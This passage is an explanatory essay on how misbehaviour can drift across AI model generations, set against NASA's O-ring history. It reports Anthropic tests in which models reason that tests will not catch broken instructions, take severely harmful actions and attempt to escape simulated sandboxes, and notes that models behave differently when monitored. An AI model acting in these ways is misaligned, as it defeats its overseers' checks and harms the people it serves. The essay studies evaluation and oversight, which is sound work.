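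Training tasks could also pass bad habits from one model to the next, even if no model learns from another. Anthropic trained a variant of Opus 4.8 on tasks that rewarded cheating and then put it in a simplified simulation of a real cyberattack. The variant carried out the attack in 38 percent of runs, while eight ordinary models never did. A developer who kept reusing flawed tasks could therefore reproduce the same habit in each new model, just as an old review chart can keep a limit in use after everyone who set it has left.

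Anthropic found biased reasoning during ordinary training. In Mythos 5's training, the most common form, at 42 percent of flagged episodes, was an argument that the tests would not check whether the model had broken an instruction. Late in training, between 2.0 and 2.7 percent of episodes were flagged for each of the five models Anthropic examined, and the share did not rise steadily from one model to the next.

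### Testing old and new models side by side

The biggest difference between human cohorts and model generations is that an AI developer can keep an old model and test it again years later. This makes drift between models much easier to measure. At Thiokol, for example, nobody in 1985 could ask the engineers as they had been in 1977 to judge a damaged O-ring.

Anthropic tested 11 models for biased reasoning, going back to the Claude 4 series. It ran 12 simulated scenarios five times on each model, and a grading model scored the results from 1 to 10, where lower is better. Most of the older models averaged between about 4.5 and 5.9. The two newest, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, averaged about 1.7 and 1.6. The behavior clearly improved over the whole series, although Mythos 5 was a setback.

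Anthropic attributes the improvement to changes in training that it made for other reasons. This was a kind of drift, but in a good direction. An improvement that nobody planned could also reverse without anyone noticing, so Anthropic has reason to keep measuring it.

Two other tests had less consistent results. The table shows the share of runs in which each model took at least one severely harmful action in a simulated security exercise, or tried to escape a simulated sandbox.

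| Model | Severely harmful action | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Attempts to leave the sandbox mostly became rarer, but severely harmful actions did not. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did improve on Mythos 5, as Anthropic emphasized, but both did worse than Opus 4.6. Mythos 5 was the worst of these models, so almost any successor would look like progress compared with it. Anthropic also said it was concerned to see any harmful actions at all.

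It also warned against ranking the models precisely, because the model that runs the test adapts to each model it tests and tries to draw out bad behavior. Older models may have scored better partly because they were less capable of doing harm. All the runs were simulations, so if a model acted badly because it had concluded that nothing was real, its conclusion was correct.

The tests themselves can also change. Anthropic chose the scenarios for biased reasoning because they had elicited it from Mythos 5 and other models, which probably makes those models look somewhat worse than new scenarios would. It has also made several of the new simulations standard in its pre-release testing. Developers will fix the problems these reveal, so future scores may improve faster than behavior outside the tests. Developers could keep a sealed set of scenarios that nobody trains against, but even that would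 become less reliable over time. AISI found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether anyone is monitoring them, so a model that recognizes an old test may pass only because it knows it is being tested.

Changes in the grader can also hide drift. If a developer upgrades the grading model at the same time as the model it grades, and the new grader is one point more lenient, a model whose behavior has worsened from 3 to 4 will still score 3, and the published scores will show no change. Anthropic avoided this problem by testing all 11 models in one study. A reader looking for a trend across several years of system cards can't rule it out unless the developer has also had the new grader score some of the old transcripts.

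People's interpretation of the results is the hardest part to keep fixed. Anthropic's employees interpreted the same break-ins differently in July and September. Such drift among people can allow drift among models to continue, because a model's faults can persist through several releases only if people approve them or fail to see them. New engineers at NASA could at least look at a damaged ring and form their own opinion. A new model learns what behavior is acceptable from data and rewards its developer chose, so it has much less basis for correcting the developer. But the developer can correct the model far more thoroughly than NASA could have retrained its staff.

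Anthropic's comparison measured how its models behaved, so a falling score does not show whether the people reading the results would tolerate more in 2026 than they would have in 2024. Researchers could test this by removing the dates and model names from old and new system card results and asking experienced reviewers which models they would have released. If reviewers rejected old results that the company had accepted, its standards had probably become stricter. If they accepted recent results only when they could see how bad the previous model had been, that would be good evidence of normalization.

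### What a written constitution can fix in place

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, which describes how the models should behave and is used in training them. It keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases but mostly explains the reasons for the behavior Anthropic wants. For instance, when aims conflict, Claude should generally put safety first, which includes not undermining human oversight, because current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values without anyone knowing.

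A text like this can keep some things steady because its wording changes only when somebody edits it, and readers can compare any new version with the old. Writing down the reasons also helps, because people tend to lose track of them, as NASA's reviewers did when they extended the argument for the 0.090-inch limit to unsealed rings.

But the constitution is a formal rule, and the working standard is whatever behavior Anthropic's evaluators accept. The two versions of Mythos 5 differed in their training tasks and rewards, and choosing between them would not have required changing any published principle. The constitution also covers only general-use models, while one of the four break-ins involved an internal research model.

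The wording about human oversight could therefore stay the same until 2030 while evaluators gradually counted looser behavior as compliance, much as happened with the Shuttle's requirement that hot gas should not reach the O-rings. Anthropic could check for this drift by keeping its 2026 transcripts and their human grades, then asking evaluators in 2030 to regrade the transcripts without seeing the original grades.
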